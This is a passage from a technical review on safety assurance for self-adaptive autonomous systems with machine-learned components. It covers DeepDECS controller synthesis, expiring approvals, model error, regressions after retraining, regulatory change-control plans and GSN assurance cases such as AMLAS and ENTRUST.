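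The robot on the grid always knows where it and the obstacle are. A vehicle that relies on a detector does not, and a model that assumes perfect perception can approve a decision that is dangerous in practice. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, present a method for this problem called DeepDECS. It works in three stages:

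1. Run labelled test data through the perception network and count its right and wrong answers. Keep separate counts for answers that pass a quick reliability check and answers that fail it.
2. Take a Markov model that assumes perfect perception. Replace each perfect observation with the measured probabilities of each answer and check result.
3. Search for controllers that meet the requirements in this new model, using a probabilistic model checker to test each one.

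One of the case studies involves a simulated robot that may cross paths with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait or go on. The probability of a collision-free journey must be at least 0.9. Among controllers that achieve this, the developers want the best compromise between safety and travel time.

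A prediction passes the reliability check if the network's confidence is at least 80%, as it was in 59% of the test cases. When the robot was not on a collision course, the network was right in 95% of the cases that passed the check but only 50% of those that failed. If a quarter of encounters are on a collision course, as in the study's model, the published counts imply that a prediction of "no collision" is wrong 1.8% of the time when it passes the check and 9.6% of the time when it fails. A controller can therefore let the robot drive on when a "no collision" prediction passes, and make it wait more often when the prediction fails.

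For comparison, Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers as if the network were always right. The results predicted for these controllers typically differed from the real ones. For the robot, the predictions were too pessimistic, and only two of the controllers met the collision requirement. In the second case study, a network judges how attentive a driver is, and the controller chooses alerts that keep both risk and annoyance low. In that study, none of the controllers designed assuming perfect perception met the requirements.

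They also prove that adding another reliability check can never make the best available controller worse. Even a check that is always wrong is useful once its record is known, because the controller can assume the opposite of each result. If a check is no better than chance, the controller can ignore it. The proof assumes that the probabilities in the model are correct, so it does not cover a check that was informative in testing but becomes misleading in use.

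DeepDECS does most of its computation before deployment. Finding controllers took less than an hour on a laptop for the robot and five hours on a small cluster for the driver system. During operation, the reliability checks add between 0.2 and 110 milliseconds per prediction.

### Using learning to narrow the options

Learning can also speed up the check itself. *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) studies DeltaIoT, a network of wireless sensors that researchers often use as a test case, in a scenario with 4,096 possible configurations. The aim is to lose as few data packets as possible. A linear regression predicts the packet loss of every configuration. Statistical model checking then estimates the loss of only those with predictions below a cut-off, and the system picks the one with the lowest estimate.

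Gheibi and colleagues calculated how much the guarantee weakens because the regression may discard the best configuration. Without learning, the model checker's estimate is within κ of the true packet loss with confidence 1 − α. With learning, the error bound grows to

√(r + δ) + κ

Here r is the regression's mean squared error on its training data, and δ allows for larger errors on new data. The confidence also falls, to

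(1 − η)(1 − α)² × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The designer sets η, the permitted chance that the allowance for new data is too small. There are n configurations nearly as good as the best, and each has at least a chance p of remaining after the cut. The last factor is therefore the chance that at least one of them is left to check.

Suppose the best configuration has a predicted packet loss of 7%, the regression is typically wrong by 5 percentage points, and 25 configurations are nearly as good as the best. With a cut-off of 10%, p is (10 − 7) / (2 × 5) = 0.3, and at least one of the 25 will almost certainly pass the cut-off. With a cut-off of 8%, p is 0.1, and the chance that at least one passes falls to 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. (The paper gives 0.96, which does not follow from its formula.) If α is 0.1 and η is 0.05, the overall confidence is about 71%, compared with 90% without learning.

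Even this figure may be too high. The formula assumes that the regression's errors on the 25 configurations are independent, but similar configurations are likely to have similar errors. If the regression overestimates the packet loss of one configuration, it may discard all the similar ones too.

In a test over 200 adaptation cycles, the system trained the regression for 30 cycles and then began to discard configurations. The best remaining configuration was on average 2.1 percentage points worse than the best of all 4,096, and at most 10.4 points worse. These errors stayed within the theoretical bound, but the bound is very loose. If packet loss can be as high as 100% and the regression trained on all configurations in the first 30 cycles, the bound is more than 30 points.

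If a requirement has a fixed limit, however, and the model checker still tests every configuration the regression keeps, a bad regression cannot get an unacceptable configuration approved. It can only discard acceptable ones, and if it discards them all, the system needs a fallback. Letting learning propose or narrow down the options is therefore much safer for a vehicle than letting it replace the final check.

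### Approvals that expire

A check takes time, and the situation can change before the system acts on the result. Checking a stored rule list took 2.7 seconds, during which a vehicle at 15 m/s would travel about 40 metres. Arya and colleagues avoid this problem by checking before each run, but a vehicle that adapts on the road cannot always check in advance.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often correct approvals become invalid before the system uses them. They had in mind systems where a language model, which can be slow to answer, approves or rejects each adaptation. If the answer takes 2 seconds and the system acts every quarter of a second, the approval is eight steps old when the system uses it.

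In five simulated systems, the researchers tested each proposed action with a fixed rule, first against the situation at the time of the check and then against the situation recorded eight steps later. The verdict changed, either from acceptable to unacceptable or the reverse, for 5.3% of proposed actions in the job-dispatching system and 48.4% in DeltaIoT. In DeltaIoT, the share was already close to 48% after a single step, so a faster check would hardly have helped.

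To limit the danger, Shraga and colleagues propose giving each approval an expiry time. Their Freshness-Bounded Shield estimates how long an approval will last:

horizon = safety margin / recent volatility

The number of steps an approval lasts is the safety margin divided by recent volatility. The safety margin is the distance between a measured value and its limit. Recent volatility is a running average of how much the value changes per step, calculated as 0.1 times the latest change plus 0.9 times the previous average. If packet loss is 6%, the limit is 10% and recent volatility is 0.4 points per step, the approval lasts 4 / 0.4 = 10 steps, so the system may still use it after eight. If recent volatility is 0.8 points per step, the approval lasts only five steps, so after eight the system has to use its fallback.

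The table shows the share of initially correct approvals that were invalid eight steps later.

| Simulated system | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT (wireless sensors) | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| SimTune (cloud resources) | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| mRUBiS (self-repairing online marketplace) | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| SWITCH (choice of object detector) | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| SimDex (job dispatching) | 3.4% | 0.6% |

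A shield that rejected nearly every approval would also score close to zero, so these figures do not show that the shield is useful. Shraga and colleagues examined the shield's effect on the system's average reward only for DeltaIoT. There, the shield reduced expiry to zero and the reward stayed at −960. A fixed deadline for all approvals lowered the reward to −1,200.

The shield has also not been tested with a language model, since the approvals in the table came from the fixed rule. In a separate test on DeltaIoT, 11.5% to 36.8% of the approvals given by four language models were invalid eight steps later. Some were already wrong when the models gave them, and an expiry time cannot correct those.

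The method is a heuristic and does not guarantee that an approval stays valid for the estimated number of steps. If a value can never change by more than b per step, an approval is certain to remain valid for margin / b steps. The shield uses a recent average in place of b, and the next change can be much larger. Suppose the vehicle needs at least 40 metres of visibility and currently has 100, with changes of about 1 metre per step. The estimated horizon is 60 steps, but a fog bank can cut visibility to 20 metres in a single step. A long steady period before such a change lowers the average and so lengthens the estimated horizon.

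Physics limits how fast some quantities can change. If the vehicle does not accelerate, its distance to a stationary obstacle cannot shrink faster than the vehicle's current speed. At 15 m/s, with 60 metres to the obstacle and 26.25 metres needed to stop, permission to continue is valid for 2.25 seconds. Simplex uses the same kind of reasoning to decide when to switch. Nobody can derive such a limit for visibility or the behaviour of other drivers.

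An approval can also become invalid for reasons other than age. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and withdrawing the approval when one fails. This would help with the conflicts between controllers described earlier. Suppose the vehicle has 10% of its battery to spare, and one controller gets approval for a detour that uses 7% while another gets approval for extra heating that uses 6%. If both approvals included a record of the assumed spare charge, granting the first would trigger a new check of the second.

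### When the model is wrong

All these checks test a decision against a model, so their guarantees are only as good as the model and its parameters. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes exact models.

Small errors in the parameters can reverse a result. In the fog example, a speed of 5 m/s passed at first because the vehicle noticed an obstacle too late only 0.5% of the time. If that figure came from one late reaction in 200 tests, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2.4%. At that rate, the probability of a safe arrival is 0.9976, which is too low. The speed is acceptable only up to a rate of 1%, and the developers would need about 470 tests with no more than one late reaction to be confident that the rate is that low.

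Errors can also come from a model's simplifications. The Markov model in the DeepDECS study treats successive predictions as independent, like the earlier model of the car at the pavement. The robot's network misses about 9.5% of collision courses, so under this assumption the chance of missing the same danger twice is only 0.9%. If fog or a dirty lens hides the other machine, the true chance may stay near 9.5%.

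Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues tested how much such errors matter in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025). In a driving simulator, a car with a modern object detector approached a parked car at 20 m/s from 50 metres away and had to brake in time. It crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The researchers then tried to predict the probability of a safe stop using 181,000 detection results from separate runs. An earlier method, which uses a single estimated detection probability for each range of distances, never gave a prediction that included the true value.

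Their own method replaces each detection probability with an interval. It widens the interval once to allow for the limited amount of data, and again because a detector's performance changes gradually with distance, while the model treats all distances within a band of, say, 5 metres as the same. PRISM then computes the worst and best results that any values in these intervals could produce. The resulting range included the true probability of a safe stop for every way of grouping distances that the researchers tried.

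Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the range is correct with high probability, provided the true detection probabilities fit the type of curve they use. This guarantee makes the method cautious. With wide distance groups, the range becomes so broad that the system may reject safe decisions. The experiment used only one obstacle in one simulator, and the intervals do not account for weather that is absent from the data.

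*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) handles weather differently, building a separate model of perception for each condition so that good results in sunshine don't hide bad ones in fog. The vehicle again needs a monitor to identify the current condition.

Engineers can also update the model during operation. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a vision system that learns in summer and then has to work in snow, where its measured error rates no longer apply. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to build a new controller from fresh measurements while the system is in use. But measuring a detector's errors requires knowing what was actually there, and a vehicle driving in fog has no record of the people it missed. Outcomes such as emergency stops are easier to observe, and *Leveraging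 System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) covers learning model parameters from observations of the whole system.

More accurate probabilities do not help if the model lacks a relevant state. For example, a model of the Cruise taxi with no state for a person under the car could have rated pulling over as safe.

Operational data can reveal some of these gaps. In *A Learning Approach to Enhance Assurances for Real-Time Self-Adaptive Systems*, Rodrigues, Caldas and colleagues (2018) first verified a model of body sensors that must detect a medical emergency within 250 milliseconds. They then ran a simulated prototype and searched its records for combinations of conditions that threatened the verified properties. Engineers can use the results to revise the adaptation rules and verify the model again.

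However, such a search can find only patterns in what the system records, and the taxi's software did not track the woman it was dragging. So passing a model check is not a reason to remove the fallback, which should depend as little as possible on the same model.

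## Learned components that change after deployment

Suppose the vehicle's developers collect images all winter and retrain the detector on them. The new detector takes the same input and produces the same kind of output, but its weights have changed, and most of the evidence so far describes the old weights. Premise 6 of the argument for confidence, that the evidence stays valid as learned components change, is therefore false if taken literally. A more realistic version would require developers to identify the evidence each change invalidates and replace it before anyone relies on the new component.

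### Which evidence survives

| How the component changes | Example | Who can check a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (frozen at release) | The detector keeps its original weights for years | There is no new version |
| Developers retrain and re-release it | An update every spring | The developers, before the update |
| The system retrains it as an adaptation tactic | The managing system starts retraining when recall falls | An automatic test, if the developers built one |
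| It learns continuously | The weights change after every image | Nobody, because no version lasts long enough |

A frozen detector keeps all its evidence, although its test scores become a poorer guide if the operational profile drifts.

After retraining, a piece of evidence survives if it never depended on the old weights.

| Evidence | Does it survive a retrained detector? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
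| Requirements for the vehicle | Yes | They limit speed and distance, whatever the weights |
| Proof for a braking fallback that uses only lidar | Yes | The fallback does not use the detector |
| Test scores | No | They describe the old weights, though the developers can reuse test images they kept out of training |
| Formal proof about the network | No | It covers one particular set of weights |
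| Behaviour oracle | No | It predicts the old detector's failures |
| Conformal thresholds and DeepDECS controllers | No | Developers computed them from the old detector's outputs |
| Failure-free hours | Only as background knowledge | The 3/T bound assumes that the software stays the same |

Whether a proof still holds after an update depends on which component changed. A Simplex proof holds whatever the learned controller does, so developers could retrain the controller every night without repeating the proof. But if they retrain the detector that locates obstacles for the monitor, they have to check again that the detector's errors stay within the limits the proof assumes.

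When a system retrains a component automatically, it must also automatically replace the assurance evidence that retraining invalidates. This is too slow for a component that learns continuously, so the evidence must instead cover either the learning process, such as a limit on how far the outputs may move, or guards that do not learn. In their review, Gheibi and colleagues list managing the effects of learning among the key open challenges.

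### A better detector that misses more wheelchair users

Suppose the developers compare the old and new detectors on 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of whom use wheelchairs.

| Group | Number | Old detector finds | New detector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Everyone else | 9,980 | 8,982 | 9,284 |
| All pedestrians | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 9,300 (93%) |

The new detector finds 300 more people overall, but it might do so by finding 500 that the old one missed and missing 200 that the old one found. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls each of those 200 new errors a negative flip, and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips, here 2%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which studies language models, divides by only the cases the old model got right, which would give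 2.2%. Published rates are therefore not always comparable.

If three of the wheelchair users are negative flips and one flips the other way, the negative flip rate for wheelchair users is 15%. But this could easily be chance. If the two detectors were equally good at finding wheelchair users, at least three of four flips would be negative 31% of the time.

If the loss is real, and the new detector finds only 80% of wheelchair users instead of 90%, it would still find 18 or more of the 20 in the test about a fifth of the time, and the loss would not show. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the developers need about 120 wheelchair users. At one in 500 pedestrians, that means a test set of 60,000 pedestrians, so collecting images of wheelchair users on purpose would be much cheaper. The developers also have to decide in advance which groups to check,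 because with 40 rare groups the same test would flag up to two on average even if the update had harmed none of them.

According to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), the straightforward method of training on old and new data together leads to a high rate of negative flips, which are inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds that an update can also lose robustness on individual inputs, which developers may miss if they repeat only the accuracy tests.

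Engineers can look for regressions by running both detectors on the same images while only the old one influences the driving. In the example, the detectors disagree about 700 of the 10,000 pedestrians, and people have to label only those. The method doesn't reveal pedestrians that both detectors miss, but those misses are not regressions.

### Deciding whether to retrain

The possibility of regressions is one reason not to retrain at every opportunity. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule:

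retrain when P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

P(shift) is the probability that the world has really changed. The churn cost covers computing, the risks of deployment and possible regressions, while the bias cost is that of continuing with an outdated model. If the churn cost is 2,000 euros and the bias cost is 10,000 euros, retraining is worthwhile once P(shift) exceeds 20%. For a vehicle, the cost of an undetected regression is the hardest figure to estimate.

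Casimiro, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Adapting Machine Learning Components*, let the managing system make this decision. Their framework works in four steps:

1. Describe the learned component by its confusion matrix and by the data it has gathered since it was last trained.
2. Predict how retraining now would change the matrix.
3. Use PRISM to compute the expected utility of retraining and of doing nothing. The calculation includes the cost of retraining, its delay and the effect of wrong predictions on the rest of the system.
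4. Carry out the better option.

Their main example is a fraud-detection system. A learned model estimates how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent, and fixed rules accept it, block it or send it for review. The researchers retrained the model 315 times, at 10-hour intervals, and recorded its performance before and after each retraining. A second model learned from these records to predict the benefit of the next retraining. Across experiments, they varied the share of frauds the system had to catch (from 50% to 90%), the price of retraining, and its delay (up to five hours).

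The resulting strategies came significantly closer to optimal than retraining periodically or in reaction to poor performance. The first experiments assumed that the operator learns immediately how good the model is. Later work used an estimate of the model's quality instead, which is more realistic because a bank may not discover a fraud for weeks.

An earlier, simpler version of the framework shows when retraining is worthwhile. A model had to send each computing job to the faster of two platforms. It was right 95% of the time for a familiar kind of job but only 50% of the time for an unfamiliar kind. Retraining was worthwhile when it was cheap and quick and unfamiliar jobs were common. It was seldom worthwhile when most jobs ran equally fast on both platforms, because a wrong choice then did little harm.

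This version used a formula in which retraining raises accuracy in proportion to the remaining errors and the amount of new data. With 95% accuracy, six new examples and an impact factor of 0.1, the gain is 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3 percentage points. The formula never lowers accuracy for any class, so it could not have represented the loss among wheelchair users. The fraud study's records of real retrainings can include losses if the researchers measure them for each group.

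*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) tested three retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs: retraining on a fixed schedule, when the error rate passes a threshold, or when a statistical test detects drift. When the model also learned a little from every example, the choice of policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. When the model was frozen between retrainings, the choice changed accuracy after the drift by 15 to 55 percentage points. The fixed schedule beat the other two policies when drift was sudden or gradual, and they did better only when conditions alternated. The error threshold triggered most of its permitted retrainings in response to noise before the drift began, and the statistical test failed to detect gradual drift.

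Delay can also cancel scheduled retrainings without anybody noticing. With 20 retrainings spread evenly over 10,000 steps, one is due every 500 steps. If training and deployment take 520 steps, each retraining is still in progress when the next is due, so only every other one takes place.

Dasari considered Casimiro and colleagues' fraud data but rejected them for the main experiments. Although 190 of the 428 features had shifted significantly, the model's performance did not consistently fall. This supports Casimiro and colleagues' hypothesis that retraining is not always worth it, and it means that a drift alarm on the inputs is a weak reason to retrain.

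The good results for continuous learning come from a simple linear model that received the correct answer after every prediction, and the vehicle's detector does not get this feedback.

### A loop that watches the learner

The learner may also sit in the managing system, where it predicts the effects of each configuration. Gheibi and Weyns (2022), in *Lifelong Self-Adaptation*, add a second feedback loop above the managing system to keep such a learner up to date:

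1. A knowledge manager records what the managing system observed in each cycle, the state of the learner and the action that followed.
2. A task manager compares recent data with the data from earlier tasks. If they resemble none of these, it declares a new task. In the experiments, an autoencoder for each known task supplied the comparison.
3. A knowledge miner collects the data for that task and can ask a human operator for correct labels.
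4. A knowledge-based learner tunes and retrains the models and installs them in the managing system.

A "task" here can be just a new pattern in the data. In a simulation of the DeltaIoT sensor network, periods of radio interference began suddenly, as they might when construction machinery starts up nearby. Median packet loss rose from 5.25% to 8.84% even with perfect knowledge, and from 6.23% to 19.56% with an ordinary online learner. The second loop kept it to about 11.5%, or 10% when the loop could also switch to another learning method.

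Retraining in every cycle on all past data worked about as well, but each round took longer than the last. After 6,500 cycles, or roughly six weeks, training would no longer have finished in time for the next decision. The second loop avoids this by limiting how much data it uses.

In another experiment, a classifier identified gases from 16 sensors whose readings drifted over three years. Its mean accuracy was 0.35 when trained once and frozen, 0.77 when retrained on the latest batch, and 0.88 with the second loop. The frozen classifier's result shows that a component can become unreliable without changing after its developers approve it. Some of the second loop's advantage may come from better labels, because it asked the operator to check the five most uncertain examples whenever it found a new task.

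These gains are in average performance and do not establish that each new model is safe. The published algorithm installs a model as soon as training finishes, without an acceptance test. A regression test could be added between training and installation, but the system would need labelled examples of both the rare cases and the new ones. The task manager can also miss a change if its autoencoders do not detect it, just as an out-of-distribution monitor can miss one.

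### Predictions that change what they predict

A learner in a self-adaptive system can invalidate its own evidence even when nothing outside the system changes. *Online ML Self-adaptation in Face of Traps* (Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in simulations of drones that scare birds away from crops. The drones share a charger with too few places, so a neural network predicts how long each drone will wait, and the drone uses the prediction to decide when to join the queue.

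When the network predicted short waits, drones came to charge late, with nearly empty batteries, so they occupied the charger for longer and waits grew. After training on this data, the network predicted long waits, so drones came early and needed little charging, which made waits short again. The predictions kept swinging between short and long because using each version of the network made its training data obsolete. Training on data from several rounds instead of only the last stopped the swings, partly because neural networks tend to forget old data when they train only on new data (catastrophic forgetting).

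The vehicle could have a similar problem. If its managing system avoids the valley on foggy mornings, the vehicle collects almost no images of fog. Retraining on recent images would make the detector worse in fog, and the next measurement would give the system more reason to avoid the valley.

Three of the other difficulties that Töpfer and colleagues report concern what the evidence is about:

- **Weak baselines.** The network seemed useful next to constant predictions of 0 and 100 time steps. After trying many constants, the researchers found that always predicting about 35 worked as well as the network.
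- **A weak link between accuracy and results.** The waiting time was only one influence on the drones' decisions, so a more accurate prediction did not necessarily save more drones or crops.
- **Data that answer a different question.** A network that predicted battery levels did badly because its training data included drones that had been charging in the meantime. The decision required the level a drone would have without charging. Removing those drones from the data greatly reduced the error.

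The researchers also warn against relying on advice from the literature without experiments. They expected a neural network to predict bird activity from the time of day, but could not train one to do it well, and a much simpler method worked. With that method, the birds damaged 25.6% of the crops, compared with 34.7% for the best rule that used no forecast. Because the researchers had also tuned that rule, they could show that learning helped in this case.

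### NASA's F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, flown on a heavily modified F-15, used neural networks that continued to learn in flight to help the pilot keep control after damage or the failure of a control surface. A conventional controller relies on a fixed model of the aircraft, which becomes inaccurate when, for example, a tail surface jams.

NASA introduced the networks in stages. In 2003 flights, a network estimated the aircraft's aerodynamic behaviour, but its outputs went only to recording instruments. This is the same precaution as running a new detector alongside the old one. In later flights, a network adjusted the control commands directly and kept learning from the remaining error. Engineers limited how much it could change the commands, and the aircraft could switch back to its conventional controls.

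The engineers then simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two moving surfaces of the horizontal tail. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch. In roll, however, it tended to cause pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplify each other. The pilot could switch back to the conventional controls, but the flights did not show that the adaptive controller was acceptable overall.

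Researchers at West Virginia University, including Sampath Yerramalla and Bojan Cukic, studied how to monitor the learning itself. They used a Lyapunov function, a number that is zero when the network has learned its target and positive otherwise. If engineers can prove that learning always reduces this number, the network settles. They can prove this for a fixed set of data, but in flight the data keep changing, and the number can jump after a failure. A monitor therefore checks during operation whether the number falls again, and raises an alarm if it keeps growing.

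Such a monitor needs no list of possible failures, and it provides evidence about a learner whose weights keep changing. But it shows only that the network is converging, not that the result is safe. A network can converge on a wrong model if its sensor data is misleading. A falling network error also does not rule out an oscillation between the aircraft and its pilot.

### Approval rules for changing systems

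Regulators must decide which changes a manufacturer may make without a new approval. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without another submission.

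The FDA finalised the current guidance in August 2025. It covers all three main routes to the American market and explains which changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since finalised principles for other countries that want such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices with generative AI before release and monitor them afterwards. AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

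The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the initial assessment do not count as substantial. The Act also requires providers to deal with feedback loops in which biased outputs influence future inputs, a risk closely related to the drones' waiting times. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to the laws for those sectors, so the rule would not apply directly to the vehicle.

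European aviation guidance is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models trained before approval and then frozen, so an applicant cannot use it to justify a controller that keeps learning in operation, like the one on the F-15.

| Regime | Changes without a new approval | Learning in operation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Those in the authorised plan | Possible within the plan's limits | Final guidance since August 2025 |
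| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Non-substantial ones, including those determined in advance | Permitted within documented limits | Law since August 2024. The original start dates for high-risk systems were August 2026 and August 2027, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest |
| European aviation | No advance plan for learning; a retrained model is a change to the approved design | Outside the scope of the guidance | Concept paper of March 2024. The agency proposed more formal provisions in November 2025 |

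The American and European rules for planned changes move part of the approval from the product to the process that changes it. They work only if the plan contains a test that can reject a bad update. A plan for the vehicle's detector might permit retraining on new images from the same camera if the developers also retrain the behaviour oracle and recall does not fall in any listed group. The update in the earlier example would pass if the plan listed only "pedestrians". To block it reliably, the plan would need to list wheelchair users separately and require at least 120 of them in the test.

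## The assurance case and the people who must accept it

A regulator who approves a plan for retraining the vehicle's detector has judged only part of the evidence. Before the vehicle may drive in a city, somebody must also judge the requirements, tests, monitor, fallbacks and checks on adaptation, and decide whether together they justify enough confidence. Engineers present all of this in an assurance case, which is called a safety case if its main claim is about safety. A widely used definition requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

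### The argument as a diagram

Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. As Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues explain in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), a goal is a claim, a strategy describes how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution is an item of evidence. Engineers can also attach the context in which a claim applies and the assumptions behind it. Part of the vehicle's case could look like this:

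| Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The vehicle's risk of hitting a pedestrian is acceptably low | (top of the diagram) |
| Context 1 | City streets in clear weather, rain or light fog | Goal 1 |
| Strategy 1 | Argue separately about tested contexts, other contexts and later changes | Goal 1 |
| Goal 2 | In tested contexts, the vehicle meets its requirements | Strategy 1 |
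| Solution 1 | Test results for each kind of weather, weighted by the operational profile | Goal 2 |
| Goal 3 | In other contexts, the vehicle detects trouble and slows down or stops in time | Strategy 1 |
| Solution 2 | Tests of the monitor on conditions withheld from its training | Goal 3 |
| Solution 3 | Proof that the braking fallback can stop the vehicle | Goal 3 |
| Assumption 1 | The brakes achieve at least 6 m/s² | Goal 3 |
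| Goal 4 | Goals 2 and 3 stay true after every adaptation and update | Strategy 1 |

Goal 4 has no evidence yet, so GSN marks it with a diamond as "undeveloped".

The diagram makes it easier to see where people disagree. A critic who knows that the streets are often slippery can point to Assumption 1, because wet leaves might reduce braking to 3 m/s². But GSN does not check the reasoning. If the engineers left out Solution 2, the diagram would still be correct GSN, even though a proof about the brakes is not evidence that anything will trigger them.

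### A complete case for a pedestrian detector

The detector needs a detailed argument of its own. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage process with a GSN template for each stage. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* to SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built in a driving simulator. SMIRK's radar finds objects on a collision course, and a neural network uses the camera image to classify each object as a pedestrian or not.

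| AMLAS stage | What the developers do | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Identify the safety requirements that depend on the learned component | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements for the component | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| 3. Data | Prepare separate data for development, internal tests and verification | Simulated images, with the children kept for verification |
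| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it during development | 139,526 internal test images |
| 5. Verification | Test it on data that had no influence on training | 208,884 verification images |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the component and test the whole system | 38 simulated scenarios, and variants with small random changes |

The process produces 34 items of evidence and argument. SMIRK needed all of them even though its operational design domain was limited to a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

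SMIRK also contains an autoencoder that rejects unfamiliar images, so that the car doesn't make an emergency stop for a traffic cone. The published counts for the verification images show the drawback of rejecting images this way.

| Measure | Detector alone | With the autoencoder | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |

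Without the autoencoder, SMIRK would have failed the requirement on false detections. With it, SMIRK meets both limits but misses about 2,930 pedestrians within 50 metres instead of 165. All of the additional misses were within this distance, where there is the least time to brake. On the internal test images, the autoencoder added only 20 misses. The difference may be because children appeared only in the verification images, and the autoencoder could have rejected them as unfamiliar.

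The 7% limit is too loose to reveal this problem, so it matters where such limits come from. SMIRK's requirement of 93% accuracy within 80 metres reuses a figure from an example in AMLAS, and Hawkins and colleagues meant their examples only as clarification. Borg and colleagues report that they validated the figure in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. But a system can meet a target that is too low for safe use on the road. AMLAS does not settle whether the target is high enough, because its first template assumes that the safety requirements allocated to the component are correct. The safety case for the whole vehicle must justify that assumption.

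SMIRK's requirements also cover only upright pedestrians. A case built on them would provide no evidence about a person lying on the road, as in the Cruise accident.

### Filling placeholders at run time

AMLAS is mainly for components that developers train before release, and it produces a case for one version. A self-adaptive system may change its configuration an hour after its developers finish the case. ENTRUST, the method of Calinescu and colleagues, deals with this by leaving placeholders in the GSN diagram:

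1. Before deployment, engineers verify a model of the feedback loop. They check, for example, that it cannot get stuck and that it always reaches its fail-safe mode in time. The results fill the first placeholders.
2. Other placeholders stay empty because their evidence depends on conditions that nobody knows yet.
3. When conditions change, run-time model checking identifies the configurations that meet the requirements, and the system switches to the best one.
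4. The system puts the results into the empty placeholders and stores the completed case.

The first case study is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. If the feedback loop finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change, the vehicle must stop.

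In one test, a sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one. If the vehicle had kept its old settings, it would have taken only 13 accurate measurements every 10 metres. The feedback loop compared 147 combinations of speed and sensors, replaced the slow sensor with another and raised the speed from 2.8 to 3.2 m/s. The new assurance case contained the model checker's results for these settings.

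The second case study is a currency-trading system that chooses between two providers for each of six services, which gives 64 combinations. Each run must succeed with a probability of at least 0.9 and take no more than five seconds. If the system can't find a suitable combination within two seconds, it stops placing orders.

Verifying each general property of the feedback loop before deployment took less than 12 minutes. During operation, checking every configuration took less than 1.5 seconds for the underwater vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system. The trading system therefore has almost no time to spare. Adding a third provider for each service would increase the number of combinations to 729. At 30 milliseconds per combination, the upper limit in the study, checking them all would take about 22 seconds, and the system would have to suspend orders after every change.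 Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations and suggest faster methods for larger systems.

After an accident, investigators can use the stored cases to see what evidence justified the configuration at the time. Human operators can also inspect a new case before they approve a major change.

ENTRUST assumes that the managed system works correctly and that its requirements are right, and leaves it to other methods to check both. The researchers themselves judged whether the generated cases were valid, and no regulator has assessed the cases. If the model is wrong, ENTRUST will include the wrong result in the case as evidence.

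### Checking the argument against sensor data

A system can avoid some of these modelling errors by evaluating its assurance case directly from sensor data. Cheng, Clark and colleagues do this in *AC-ROS* for robots that use ROS, a common software framework for robotics. They tested the approach on the same small rover that Langford used.

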